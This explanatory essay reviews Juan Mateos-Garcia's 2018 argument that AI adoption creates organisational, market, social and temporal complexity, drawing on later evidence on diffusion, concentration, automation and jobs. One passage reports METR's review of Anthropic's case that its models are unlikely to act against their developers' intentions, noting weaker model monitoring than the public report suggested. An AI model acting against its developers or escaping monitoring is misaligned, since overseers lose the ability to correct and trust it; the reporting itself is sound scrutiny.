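# Juan Mateos-Garcia's "The Complex Economics of Artificial Intelligence" (2018)

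## What the essay is and what it means by complex economics

*The complex economics of artificial intelligence* is a 2018 essay about how the spread of artificial intelligence (AI) through an economy can go wrong, and what public policy can do about it. Juan Mateos-Garcia wrote it when he was Director of Data Analytics at Nesta, a British research and innovation foundation. He has since joined Google DeepMind, which lists him among its experts in the acknowledgements of *Conjecture Machines* (2026).

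The essay's abstract summarizes the whole argument in one paragraph. Mateos-Garcia also wrote a longer and looser summary, with examples and an annex of definitions, which his employer, Nesta, published on its website under the same title. In June 2019 he turned the argument into slides for Data for Policy, a conference on the use of data in government.

### The view the essay opposes

Economists writing about AI in 2018 mostly disagreed about how fast and disruptive its effects would be. Some expected AI to transform production as steam and electricity had done, but with heavier job losses because machines could take over intellectual as well as physical work. Others expected it to make existing workers more productive and to create new jobs. In the Nesta summary, Mateos-Garcia objects that both groups assume AI systems will "succeed", meaning that organisations will deploy them throughout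 the economy and become more productive and inventive as a result.

Mateos-Garcia thought the news of 2018 gave reason for doubt. He reproduced a timeline of the year's controversies by Varoon Mathur of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI. Mateos-Garcia's own list includes algorithmic failures in social media, criminal justice and self-driving cars, the manipulation of users, worse conditions for workers and bias against minorities. Meanwhile, the mass unemployment that some had forecast had not appeared.

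Mateos-Garcia's title seems to play on the subtitle of a book from the same year, *Prediction Machines: The Simple Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, by the Toronto economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb. They argue that recent AI amounts to a fall in the price of prediction. They define prediction as using information one has to generate information one lacks, as when a doctor infers a disease from symptoms. When prediction gets cheaper, firms buy more of it and use it in more decisions, but they still need human judgement to know what to do with a prediction. The three economists conclude in *Economic Policy for Artificial Intelligence* (2018) that, if AI does raise productivity, the worry is that it will spread "too slowly not too quickly".

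The complaint that economists took success for granted is a little unfair to Agrawal and colleagues, who discuss privacy, legal liability, inequality and market power. They also retell a case that would fit well in Mateos-Garcia's essay. Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker found that social media platforms showed advertisements for science and engineering education to more men than women. One algorithm set a higher price for advertising to women, and another, designed to get the most clicks per dollar, favored men because they cost less to reach. Agrawal and colleagues treat the case chiefly as a legal risk that might deter firms from adopting AI. Mateos-Garcia is more interested in explaining how a bad outcome like this arises when two systems each work as designed but together produce a result that nobody chose.

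The debate he described continues in much the same form. Carnegie Endowment (2026) sorts current opinion on AI and jobs into three camps, the "alarmed", the "patient" and the "excited", who disagree about how fast AI will displace workers and whether it will create more work than it removes.

### What counts as an AI system

In the annex to the Nesta summary, Mateos-Garcia defines an AI system as a "socio-technical" system that either informs behaviour or automates it in "dynamic situations", where conditions keep changing. "Socio-technical" means that the system includes the people who run the software and the organisation around them. Each system needs sensors to collect information about its surroundings, analysers to turn that information into decisions, and effectors to act on those decisions. The definition does not specify which techniques these parts use.

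In a bank's fraud detector, the sensors are the payment terminals and phone apps that record the amount, time and place of each purchase. The analyser consists of a statistical model trained on past payments to recognise patterns that tend to accompany fraud, and the managers who decide how suspicious a payment must look before the bank acts. The effector is the software that blocks the card. If the bank instead sends the suspicious payment to an investigator, the system informs behaviour without automating it. The situation is dynamic because thieves change their methods, so a model trained on last year's thefts may miss this year's.

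Suppose, using invented numbers, that the bank handles a million payments a day, 1,000 of them fraudulent. The detector catches 90 per cent of the frauds and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the honest payments. It raises 900 correct alerts and 9,990 false ones, so about one alert in twelve is correct. Whether the bank benefits overall depends on how many investigators it has, how angry customers get when a shop refuses their cards, and whether anyone notices when the error rate drifts.

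### Simple and complex economics

Much of that fits within the prediction model, since choosing the cut-off for an alert takes judgement. The model is less useful when several parties react to one another. For example, the shopkeeper cannot tell whether the detector works well, but the software firm that sold it can, and the thieves may move to a bank with a weaker detector.

Mateos-Garcia begins the abstract of *The complex economics of artificial intelligence* by accepting the prediction model, in which AI lowers the cost of prediction and so helps organisations manage complexity. He adds that deploying AI also creates new complexity at every level of the economy, which increases the risk of bad outcomes. In the simple account, cheaper prediction leads to better decisions and then to higher productivity, perhaps with a delay. In the complex account, the result depends on how organisations,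 markets, social groups and past choices interact, and it can be poor even when the technology works.

Mateos-Garcia draws on familiar economic ideas about incentives, information and coordination. He thought earlier critics of AI had neglected these ideas because they explained its failures mainly by who held power over whom. Neither the abstract nor the Nesta summary contains a formal model, though the word "complex" may suggest simulations or the mathematics of chaotic systems.

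Mateos-Garcia distinguishes four kinds of complexity. Organisational complexity arises because organisations adopting AI are unsure what a fallible system will do for them and what skills and checks it requires. Market complexity arises because some parties to a deal know far more about an AI system than others, which leaves room for unsafe or abusive products. Social complexity arises when people choose cheap automated services that harm others. Temporal complexity arises because today's choices about technology and business tend to narrow later ones. All four rest on his claim that AI is not a neutral technology, meaning that it could develop along several trajectories, some better for society than others, and that policy can influence which one it takes.

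### Whether AI is a general purpose technology

The comparison with steam and electricity comes from a body of economics about general purpose technologies, which most sectors use, which keep improving, and which prompt further inventions in the sectors that adopt them. Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg gave the standard definition in 1995. It has three criteria, which Vannuccini and Prytkova (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence's New Clothes*, set out as follows:

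- General applicability: a wide range of industries can use the technology as an input.
- Technological dynamism: its performance or efficiency keeps improving quickly.
- Innovational complementarities: it raises the return on innovation in the industries that use it.

These properties reinforce one another. A better electric motor gives a factory owner more reason to redesign the factory, and the redesigned factory needs more motors, which gives the motor maker more reason to improve them again. But each side gains from the other's investment without paying for it, so both may invest too little or wait for the other to invest first. In this theory, an economy can therefore get stuck with a promising technology that nobody exploits properly, or take a long time to benefit from it. American factories gained little from electric power until they rearranged their layouts around small motors,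 decades after electricity arrived.

Economists who treat AI as a prediction technology usually explain missing productivity gains as a delay. The White House's *An Economic Framework for Understanding Artificial Intelligence* (2024) cites Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb's 2022 view that AI was in "the between times", when society had seen the technology's potential but was far from realising it. Mateos-Garcia's doubt is therefore hard to test with productivity figures alone, because they can look the same for years whether firms are slowly learning to use AI or using it badly.

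His own use of the label varies. Neither the abstract nor the Nesta summary contains the term, and in the summary he attributes the comparison with steam and electricity to other economists. But in the 2019 slides he calls AI a "hyper-General Purpose Technology".

By then he had helped to test the idea in *Deep learning, deep change* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2018). The paper studied deep learning, the technique behind most recent AI, in which successive layers of artificial neurons learn increasingly abstract patterns in data. The researchers took about 134,000 computing papers from arXiv, a website where researchers post their work, and picked out roughly 15,000 on deep learning with a program that finds clusters of related words. They then devised a test for each part of the definition.

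They measured growth by deep learning's share of all the papers, which rose from 3 per cent before 2012 to 15 per cent afterwards. They measured generality by its share within each branch of computer science, which rose in almost all of them, most of all in fields such as computer vision. They measured impact by citations, and found that in most branches deep learning made up a larger share of the most cited quarter of papers than of papers overall.

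Klinger and colleagues also mapped where the research came from and found that China's share of deep learning papers was more than double its share of other computing papers. The leading countries' share of influential work fell around 2012, when the field opened up, and then rose again, which suggested that the chance for newcomers was closing. Regions that had both related research and related companies tended to specialise more in deep learning later, though the statistical model accounted for only about a sixth of the variation between regions.

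This is good evidence that researchers adopted deep learning quickly and widely. It is weaker evidence of adoption across the economy, because the fields in the generality test were all branches of computing, and a method can spread from computer vision to robotics without reaching industries such as construction. The paper also concedes that citations may measure attention more than usefulness.

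Vannuccini, whom Mateos-Garcia thanks in the Nesta summary, examined this gap with Prytkova. Borrowing a distinction between a technology with many uses and one in wide use, they argue that AI had many uses but that most industries outside online retail and marketing barely relied on it. In 2019, AI jobs made up 2.4 per cent of American job postings in the information sector, the highest share of any sector, and 0.1 per cent in construction. In a US Census Bureau survey of about 4.6 million firms, 2.8 per cent were using or testing machine learning in 2017, compared with 5.5 per cent for touchscreens and customer kiosks.

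Vannuccini and Prytkova raise objections that would still apply if adoption figures were better. AI improves when chips, data and algorithms advance together, and different customers want improvements in different parts. Makers of self-driving cars want chips that use less energy, while drug companies want algorithms whose reasoning they can follow. To Vannuccini and Prytkova, AI therefore looks more like a network than a single invention that its makers supply to everyone. They add that AI has close substitutes. If firms switched it off, most could go back to older software or human staff, whereas few could do without electricity.

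Vannuccini and Prytkova prefer to call AI a large technical system, a term from the history of technology for networks such as railways and energy supply, in which equipment, organisations and rules develop together. Powerful "system builders" shape such a network, and as it grows it gains "momentum", which makes it hard to redirect. It is therefore important to identify the main choices about its direction early. In the journal version of *Artificial Intelligence's new clothes* (2024), they warn that the AI industry and its imbalances of power are already "rapidly ossifying".

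Mateos-Garcia's argument depends very little on whether AI is a general purpose technology. A bank can buy a bad fraud detector that harms its customers whether or not farms and hospitals also use AI. If AI is general purpose, the problem is larger, since failures in a technology that most sectors use would do more harm than failures confined to online advertising. There is also one more reason for public support, because makers and users of AI each ignore the benefits their investments bring to the other. In other respects, Vannuccini and Prytkova's alternative fits his argument better. He already defines AI systems as socio-technical, and his worry about getting stuck on a poor trajectory is close to what they mean by momentum.

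Their figures on use are out of date. They describe the years before chatbots brought AI to the general public, and by February 2026 the San Francisco Fed's *Driving AI Adoption and Navigating the Transition* (2026) described adoption as "rapid and uneven". Deeper use takes longer. According to the International Center for Law & Economics' *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets* (2026), large-scale diffusion began only recently, and firms typically reorganise some time after first adoption. *A new golden age of discovery* (Griffin, Wallace and colleagues, 2024), an essay Mateos-Garcia co-wrote at his new employer, reports the same gap in science. One in three postdoctoral researchers used language models for chores such as literature reviews and coding, but far fewer scientists had built their research methods around AI.

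Software has since moved beyond that stage. Google DeepMind reports that coding agents, which are AI systems that plan and carry out programming work, changed how engineers work in barely a year. The same kind of agent now proposes drug candidates and proves theorems. This weakens Vannuccini and Prytkova's description of AI programs as tied to a single task, and makes the general purpose label more plausible than it was in 2021. Their comparison with infrastructure has held up better. In the same article, Google DeepMind urges governments to secure scientists' access to AI agents, much as they once had to provide access to supercomputers.

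## Why organisations and markets may deploy AI badly

Organisations may adopt AI quickly and still use it badly. Mateos-Garcia uses two of his four kinds of complexity, organisational and market, to explain why.

### Errors and the cost of catching them

A firm that buys an AI system hopes to make more and better decisions. In the Nesta summary, Mateos-Garcia points out that the system will also make mistakes, especially when conditions change unexpectedly. The firm therefore needs new skills, equipment and procedures, as well as a way to catch errors, and it has to pay for much of this before it knows whether the system works.

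Mateos-Garcia had already formally modelled part of this problem in *To Err is Algorithm*, which compares the benefits of extra algorithmic decisions with the cost of extra errors. Boing Boing's *Algorithmic decision-making* (2017) quotes his explanation of why automation reaches a limit. As the number of decisions grows, the algorithm becomes less accurate and the wage bill for supervision rises, because supervisors have to check decisions one by one. Eventually another automated decision costs more than it earns.

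The more a mistake costs, the more accurate an AI system must be to be worth using. Suppose, in an invented example much simpler than Mateos-Garcia's model, that a correct decision earns £1 in both advertising and medicine, while a wrong one costs £1 in advertising and £99 in medicine. An advertiser profits from any system that is right more than half the time, but a hospital needs one that is right more than 99 per cent of the time. If the system is right 95 per cent of the time, 1,000 unsupervised decisions earn the advertiser £900 and lose the hospital £4,000. If the hospital pays reviewers 30p per decision and they stop nine errors in ten, it makes £155, but at 50p per decision it loses £45.

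Supervision can also fail because of staff incentives. Korinek and Vipra's *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024) mentions American hospitals where nurses may override an algorithm with a doctor's approval, but face penalties if the algorithm turns out to be right. So a cautious nurse may follow it even when she knows it is wrong. Michael Luca and colleagues found the opposite problem in Boston, where health inspectors often ignored an algorithm that was better than they were at choosing which restaurants to inspect. Mateos-Garcia recounts the study in *The Economics of AI Today*, an article in The Gradient about a 2019 economics conference.

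Mateos-Garcia predicts that this uncertainty will lead to too much AI in some places and too little in others. Managers who are too optimistic will deploy disappointing systems that fail in surprising ways, while those who are too pessimistic will pass up good ones. He expects "AI bubbles" in technology and advertising, and delays in health and government, where mistakes are more serious. Products designed for other industries may also be a poor fit for hospitals and public agencies.

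Other economists explain the same divides without assuming excessive optimism or pessimism. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, in *Similarities and Differences in the Adoption of General Purpose Technologies*, emphasise "co-invention", which means devising new processes to go with a new technology. Large firms have more resources for this work, and firms in big cities can draw on more local expertise. Agrawal and colleagues cite Timothy Bresnahan's argument that only information technology companies had so far gained much from AI, because they already had the data and could adapt their workflows quickly. Calvino and Criscuolo, in *Generative AI And Productivity*, likewise report that firms using AI tend to be larger than others and were more productive to begin with.

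If that explanation is right, a hospital that adopts AI later than an advertiser may be making a sensible choice, as in the example above when reviewing costs 50p. The divide is a failure only if the laggards would gain by adopting. The Boston restaurant inspections look like such a case, but one city's inspections are weak evidence about government as a whole.

The clearest support for Mateos-Garcia's worry about skills comes from an older technology, electronic medical records. David Dranove and colleagues, whose work Agrawal and colleagues summarise, found that the records' effect on American hospitals' costs depended on whom the hospitals could hire. Those in cities with many health IT workers eventually cut their costs after adopting the records. Hospitals without such workers nearby were still paying substantially more six years after adoption, with little benefit.

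Evidence about newer AI shows a similar gap between what the technology can do and what firms gain from it. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) lists field studies in which call centre staff became 14 per cent more productive and programmers finished a task 56 per cent faster. It also cites a McKinsey survey in which 80 per cent of firms using generative AI, which produces text, images or code, saw no tangible effect on company-wide earnings, though many respondents reported savings in particular departments.

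The survey fits Mateos-Garcia's account and the delay theory equally well. Some gains may also go unmeasured. The International Center for Law & Economics cites Diane Coyle and John Lourenze Poquiz's argument that national accounts can miss quality improvements and time savings. McKinsey's figures are also from early 2025, before much of the recent progress in coding agents.

### Experiments that others can copy

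Nobody knows beforehand which uses of AI will work, so someone has to try them. Mateos-Garcia thinks each firm will try too few because others can copy what it learns. In another invented example, an experiment costs a firm 10 and returns 6 to it, while five followers each learn something worth 2. The experiment is worth 16 to society, 6 more than it costs, but the firm would lose 4, so it will not run it. The followers could pay for the experiment together, but each would prefer to let the others pay.

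The firm has two ways to make the experiment worthwhile. It could charge each follower 1 for the lesson, which would raise its own return to 11 and still leave every follower better off, but this works only if it can stop them from copying for free. If imitators would take some of its customers, it could instead earn more by keeping the result secret. The experiment might then go ahead, but the followers would miss out on their gain of 10. Mateos-Garcia expects firms to do both, becoming secretive and seeking data, computing power and skills that rivals find hard to imitate and may have to buy.

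There is now good evidence of secrecy among the leading AI developers. Korinek and Vipra note that most laboratories shared their findings about model design quite freely until ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, after which fierce competition led them to stop.

A more recent case is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Anthropic gave METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, extensive access to private information. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it was protecting confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". This is very close to the motive Mateos-Garcia described, although such secrecy may also make AI safer if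 it slows a race between developers.

Evidence that copying discourages the experiments themselves is much weaker. Developers have kept investing heavily even though rivals catch up quickly, and some have given valuable work away. In *The Economics of AI Today*, Mateos-Garcia reports Daniel Rock's finding that when Google released TensorFlow, its software for building machine learning systems, companies that already employed AI specialists rose in market value. Google created and released the software despite this large spillover.

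A company can afford to share what it develops when it earns its money elsewhere. Korinek and Vipra give this as one reason why Meta let anyone download its Llama models, since Meta makes its money from advertising and gave up little revenue by releasing them. A hospital that works out how to supervise a diagnostic system has no comparable business to fund its experiments. Mateos-Garcia's argument therefore seems stronger for ordinary adopters than for the largest technology companies.

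### When one side knows more

Economists call someone who acts on another person's behalf the agent, and the person who relies on them the principal. If the agent knows more and the principal cannot check, the agent can cut corners with little fear of punishment. Mateos-Garcia thinks AI makes this problem common, because outsiders can rarely tell what goal a system pursues, or even whether a person is secretly doing work that a company says it has automated.

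Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a safe fraud detector is worth 10 to a bank and costs 7 to make, while an unsafe one is worth 3 and costs 2. Banks cannot tell the two apart, and half the detectors on sale are unsafe, so a bank will pay at most the average value, 6.5. That is less than a safe detector costs to make, so its makers leave the market or start cutting corners too, in a race to the bottom on safety.

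Once banks realise that only unsafe detectors remain, they will pay no more than 3. If a scandal then shows that unsafe detectors do more harm than good, banks will stop buying detectors, even though a safe one would have been worth making. A large bank might instead build a safe detector for 8 and keep a gain of 2. A small bank with fewer payments to protect could not justify the expense.

Mateos-Garcia describes three forms of this problem. One involves AI researchers, who may exaggerate benefits, play down risks or publish results that nobody can reproduce. He blames overselling for the "AI winters", periods when trust in the field collapsed and disappointed funders stopped supporting it. Useful research probably lost its funding too.

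Researchers at AI companies now have to persuade regulators, customers and the public as well as funders. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) on how AI has affected the company's research. Anthropic told the public that AI had made the work significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just under 2. It thought the true figure was more likely to be lower than higher, but called a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

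In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A reader with only the public report would have found it hard to judge whether they had.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, the METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) found a similar gap when they assessed Anthropic's case that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. They agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. Examples left out of the public version of Anthropic's report made them think that the company monitored its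 models less well than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review. It redacted nothing, but the reviewers relied solely on what the company had chosen to include in its internal report.

This is strong evidence of information asymmetry, but it does not look like a simple race to the bottom. Anthropic invited critics in and let them publish unwelcome conclusions. Earlier in the year, METR (2026) had issued an updated review of the company's February report because it expected the public text to change. A developer would have little reason to do this if it gained nothing from being trusted.

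Mateos-Garcia also worries that organisations adopting AI may use a brittle system for a job it cannot do, exploit personal data or manipulate their users. Organisations can also misuse AI unintentionally. Calvino and Criscuolo describe an experiment in which AI improved management consultants' work on tasks within its abilities but made their answers worse on tasks outside those abilities. A client who sees only the finished advice cannot easily tell which kind of task it was.

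The evidence on this point is more mixed than Mateos-Garcia's summary suggests, since AI can also reduce information asymmetries. In *The Economics of AI Today*, he reports a study by Susan Athey and colleagues that used detailed data on speed and braking from rides in Chicago. UberX drivers, whose work depended on customer reviews, gave better rides than UberTaxi drivers, and the worst drivers tended to improve when they were told about their performance. Passengers gained some protection against bad driving, but the platform learned much more about its drivers than they knew about it.

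He reports a similarly mixed result in mortgage lending. Adair Morse and colleagues found that automated lenders discriminated less against Latino and African-American borrowers than face-to-face lenders did. They still discriminated because their systems used proxies for ethnicity, which a borrower is unlikely to notice.

In the remaining case, the algorithm goes wrong. It may overfit, learning accidents in its training data as if they were real patterns. It may pursue a goal that differs from what the organisation wants, as when a news site's algorithm increases clicks by provoking outrage. Or several systems may react to one another and cause a sudden crash that none of their owners intended. Mateos-Garcia expects that a serious enough accident could make a whole market abandon AI.

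Calling this an information asymmetry is a stretch, because the owner may know as little as the customer. Anthropic, for example, lists as a limitation in its *Risk Report* that its models may have stronger hidden capabilities than it believes. Disclosure helps when a company conceals a known fault, but when nobody knows about the fault, someone has to look for it, and the shortage of shared experiments becomes the more serious problem.

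### Three routes to concentration

Mateos-Garcia expects these failures to strengthen firms that are already large. These firms may hoard data, computing power and skills, develop AI in-house because they do not trust suppliers, or run platforms that users find hard to leave. This lock-in depends on early choices limiting later ones.

Korinek and Vipra provide the fullest test of the hoarding argument. They cite Fletcher's 2024 finding that 79 per cent of American news sites blocked the programs OpenAI used to collect text. This blocking favours companies that have their own data. The share of new AI PhDs who went into industry rose from 21 per cent in 2004 to 73 per cent in 2022, and researchers prefer employers with plenty of computing power. Nvidia sold an estimated 98 per cent of the specialised chips that data centres use for AI.

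Much of this concentration would exist even if companies shared their research. Spending on computing for leading models roughly tripled each year, and training Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023 cost about $130 million in computing alone. A company that can spread that cost over millions of customers has an advantage over one that cannot. Secrecy adds to that advantage, but it is probably not the main cause of concentration.

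The argument about distrust has less support. Large technology companies have indeed entered one another's markets, and Google designs its own AI chips. But Korinek and Vipra attribute these moves mostly to the need for chips and data, though they also mention quality control and the danger of depending on a single partner. Most other firms rent AI from a supplier, the opposite of what Mateos-Garcia predicted. In *The Economics of AI Today*, he describes a model by Jackson and Kanik in which renting AI also leads to concentration, because firms replace their own workers with services from a few AI companies.

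Users' reluctance to switch seems to matter more. At the end of 2023, OpenAI and its partner Microsoft together had 69 per cent of the market for generative AI. A year later rival models were nearly as good, but OpenAI still had a large lead in users and revenue. Microsoft and Google also build AI into office software that people already use. However, Korinek and Vipra think chatbots lack one of the main strengths of a social network, since a ChatGPT user gains little when other people join.

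Competition among the developers of leading models has so far been stronger than any of these arguments suggest. In the first draft of their paper, in September 2023, Korinek and Vipra described OpenAI's GPT-4 as clearly ahead. By November 2024, 16 laboratories had produced better models than the original GPT-4, and prices barely covered the cost of running the models. Elon Musk's xAI had reached third place within 17 months of its founding. On a public ranking based on users' votes, the top model had only a 57.7 per cent chance of beating the fourth and, by the same formula, about a 60 per cent chance of beating Meta's Llama 3.1, which was free to download. A firm that distrusted its supplier could therefore run a model nearly as good on its own computers, which it could not have done if the leaders had kept their advantages to themselves.

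Such competition may not last. Korinek and Vipra point out that digital platforms also competed fiercely and at a loss for years before one or a few of them took over each market. The abstract of the journal version of their paper, *Concentrating intelligence* (2025), still includes both the competition and the risk of concentration. Korinek and Vipra also describe a route that Mateos-Garcia does not list, in which a laboratory with better AI uses it to build the next version faster and pulls further ahead. METR's figures for Anthropic suggest that AI already speeds up such work considerably. This speedup will widen the leader's advantage only if rivals get a smaller boost from their own models.

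Mateos-Garcia predicts a divide between firms that lead in AI and firms that follow. He cites work by Prasanna Tambe and colleagues, who found that the value of AI-related skills and know-how was concentrated in a small group of "superstar firms". Calvino and Criscuolo's finding that adopters were already larger and more productive also supports his prediction. Both findings predate the cheap and capable models of 2026, which may have made it easier for small firms to catch up.

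### Can the theory be wrong?

Mateos-Garcia predicts that some organisations will adopt too much AI and others too little. Taken that loosely, his theory fits almost any adoption figure. If hospitals bought few AI systems, he could attribute that to excessive caution, and if they bought many, to euphoria. In the abstract of the Nesta essay, he mentions "AI divides" but doesn't say how wide he expects them to be.

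Mateos-Garcia's theory is easier to test on the least promising projects that each industry approves. If technology and advertising firms are too optimistic, they should lose money on many of these projects and later withdraw them. If hospitals and governments are too cautious, even the least promising projects they approve should do well, because they have turned down others that were nearly as good. Equal failure rates across industries, or higher rates in hospitals, would count against the theory.

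If Mateos-Garcia is right that the risk of being copied discourages firms from experimenting, they should run more experiments when they can protect the results or when someone else shares the cost. If they run just as many when rivals can copy everything, that risk is not holding them back.

If the delay theory is the full explanation, most adopters should see gains after several years. On Mateos-Garcia's account, some will keep losing money for as long as they lack the right skills and checks. The results at Dranove's hospitals fit Mateos-Garcia's account better, but many firms have not used generative AI for long enough to show which explanation fits them.

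## Costs that fall on others, and lock-in to one kind of AI

A firm that deploys AI badly bears at least some of the costs of its mistakes. Mateos-Garcia's other two kinds of complexity, social and temporal, concern costs that fall on people who did not make the decision, now or later.

### The automator's dilemma

In the Nesta summary, Mateos-Garcia gives the examples of e-commerce platforms and car-hailing apps, which customers choose because they are cheap or convenient. That choice may make workers' jobs less secure or more closely monitored, reduce safety and privacy, and strengthen dominant firms. Customers can easily ignore these effects because they are indirect or hidden. If everybody does, they may all end up with more disruptive automation than they want, which he calls the automator's dilemma.

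Suppose, in an invented example, that 100 people can each save 10 by switching to an automated service, and that each switch imposes a cost of 15, which all 100 share equally. A person who switches saves 10 and bears 0.15 as their share of the cost of that switch, so switching leaves them 9.85 better off whatever the others do. Everyone therefore switches. Each person then saves 10 but bears 15 in costs from all 100 switches, and so loses 5.

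This result depends on the cost being larger than the saving. If the cost were 8, everybody would gain 2. It also depends on each person bearing only a small part of the cost they cause. Finally, the group must be unable to enforce an agreement to abstain, since anyone who broke it would gain 9.85.

The result also depends on everyone sharing the cost equally, which poorly describes the harms Mateos-Garcia has in mind. Suppose 20 of the 100 people are drivers who bear the whole cost. If everybody uses the automated service, each driver loses 65 and everyone else gains 10. The group still loses 500 in total, but 80 people are better off and would vote against any limit. This conflict of interest becomes a dilemma again only if the same thing happens in other trades too. With five trades of 20 people, each person gains 10 five times as a customer, loses 75 once as a worker, and ends up 25 worse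 off. The abstract of the Nesta essay describes something like this, with people accepting extreme AI "in other sectors" in exchange for lower prices.

Mateos-Garcia adds that powerful groups may arrange for AI to affect others but not themselves. In the example, a trade that kept itself exempt would gain 40 per person while everyone else lost 35. He expects such unfairness to lead to a popular backlash against AI.

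An economist might object that lower wages are not an externality in the usual sense. If a driver earns 5 less because passengers pay 5 less, the loss may be unfair, but society is no poorer. For the harm to exceed the saving, there must be further losses, such as those from accidents or long spells of unemployment. Mateos-Garcia does not estimate the size of these losses.

### Other accounts of excessive automation

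Lost demand is one possible source of waste. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models an industry of *N* identical firms that each decide how many workers to replace with AI. A firm that automates a job saves *s*, the difference between the wage and the cost of the AI. The displaced worker then spends *ℓ* less, and all the firms share the lost revenue, so each firm weighs *s* against only *ℓ*/*N*. With a saving of 10, a loss of 15 and 100 firms, the arithmetic is the same as in the automator's dilemma above, and the firms' owners lose along with their workers.

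Competition makes excessive automation worse. When a firm with many rivals automates, most of the resulting loss of demand falls on those rivals. A monopolist bears the whole loss, so it has no reason to automate too much.

The model also allows for some jobs being harder to automate than others. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas give an example in which AI costs 30 per cent of the wage, workers spend half their income on the industry's products, and displaced workers recover 30 per cent of their lost pay. Firms in a very competitive industry then automate twice as much as would maximise their joint profits. But some automation is profitable for the industry as a whole. Each displaced worker's spending on the industry's products falls by 35 per cent of a wage, so owners would collectively prefer no automation only if AI cost more than 65 per cent of the wage. This becomes less likely as AI gets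 cheaper.

The result also depends on what work displaced workers find. If they quickly found equally well-paid work, the externality would disappear, and if they found better-paid work, firms would automate too little. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think both outcomes are unlikely because workers displaced in the past suffered large, lasting losses of earnings, but they concede that AI has not yet displaced enough people to test the model. Falling profits during mass layoffs would be a sign that the model is right.

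This model differs from Mateos-Garcia's argument in an important way, because the automator's dilemma starts with customers who want cheaper goods. In the model's basic version, firms produce as much as before and sell it at lower prices, but the model includes only wages and profits, so it leaves out the benefit to customers.

In *The Wrong Kind of AI?* (2020), Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo worry that developers are choosing to build "so-so" automation, which replaces workers without raising productivity much, and neglecting AI that could create new tasks for people. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas point out that this could distort the decisions of even a single firm with no rivals. It also limits what customers can do about the automator's dilemma, because a considerate customer cannot buy a service that helps workers if nobody has developed one.

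*A Better Way to Think About AI* (Autor and Manyika, 2025) discusses automation that disappoints its owner. In 1984 General Motors opened a "factory of the future" in Michigan, where robots tried to fit Buick bumpers to Cadillacs and spray-painted one another. The company closed it in 1992. Autor and Manyika argue that automating a whole job when a machine can do only part of it is generally worse than designing the machine to work with people. That is good advice for organisations, but General Motors bore the losses from its own error, whereas in the automator's dilemma the buyer gets what they wanted and others bear the losses.

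### Unfair decisions in public services

Mateos-Garcia thinks governments may create the same problem when they automate public services to save money. The automated systems may make biased decisions about vulnerable people, who depend on the services and have little influence over how they work.

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority used a program to score applications for the risk of error or fraud, and staff examined those with high scores. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how the program gave higher risk scores to applicants without Dutch nationality. Officials wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud and demanded repayments that ruined many of them. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

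The program was only one cause of the harm. Officials could reclaim a family's entire benefit over a small mistake, and parents struggled to find out what they had supposedly done wrong. A fairer score would have spread the investigations more evenly but left the punishment just as harsh. This supports Mateos-Garcia's definition of an AI system, which includes the people and organisation around the software.

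Amsterdam later tried to build a fairer program for choosing which welfare applications to investigate. Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and the newspaper *Trouw* described the project in 2025. An early version wrongly flagged migrants more often than others. The developers corrected this, but in a live trial the new version wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often, and it did no better than human caseworkers. Careful testing had not removed the bias, but it did reveal it before the program came into general use, and the city abandoned the program.

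### Jobs since 2018

Mateos-Garcia wrote in 2018 that the "robotic job apocalypse" had not arrived. It still has not, but there are signs that AI is making it harder for young people to enter some occupations.

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used American payroll records up to September 2025. They found a 16 per cent relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, after allowing for shocks to particular firms. Employment of experienced workers held steady. The losses were concentrated where AI automates work rather than helping people do it, a distinction Acemoglu and Restrepo emphasise. The 16 per cent figure is from the November 2025 version of the paper, which was revised in August 2026.

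In occupations exposed to AI, employment seems to be changing more through hiring than through firing. Kaymak's *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (2026) found that American unemployment had risen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, especially among the young, because people were taking longer to find work, not because they were losing jobs faster. *Generative AI*, by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, found that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in exposed occupations. Fewer contracts were ending too, and total employment did not differ significantly between firms that used AI intensively and other firms.

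Other researchers have found no clear effect. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, studied American unemployment from June to August 2026. The rate for recent graduates did not jump compared with previous summers, nor did it rise significantly relative to the rates for older graduates or young people without degrees. Including people who wanted a job but did not count as unemployed did not change this result. EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that the Yale Budget Lab also found no clear sign of an effect on employment in October.

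These results are compatible. A graduate who cannot get a programming job may take one in a less exposed occupation, which lowers employment among young programmers without raising unemployment. The graduate may still earn less or have wasted some training, which unemployment figures do not measure.

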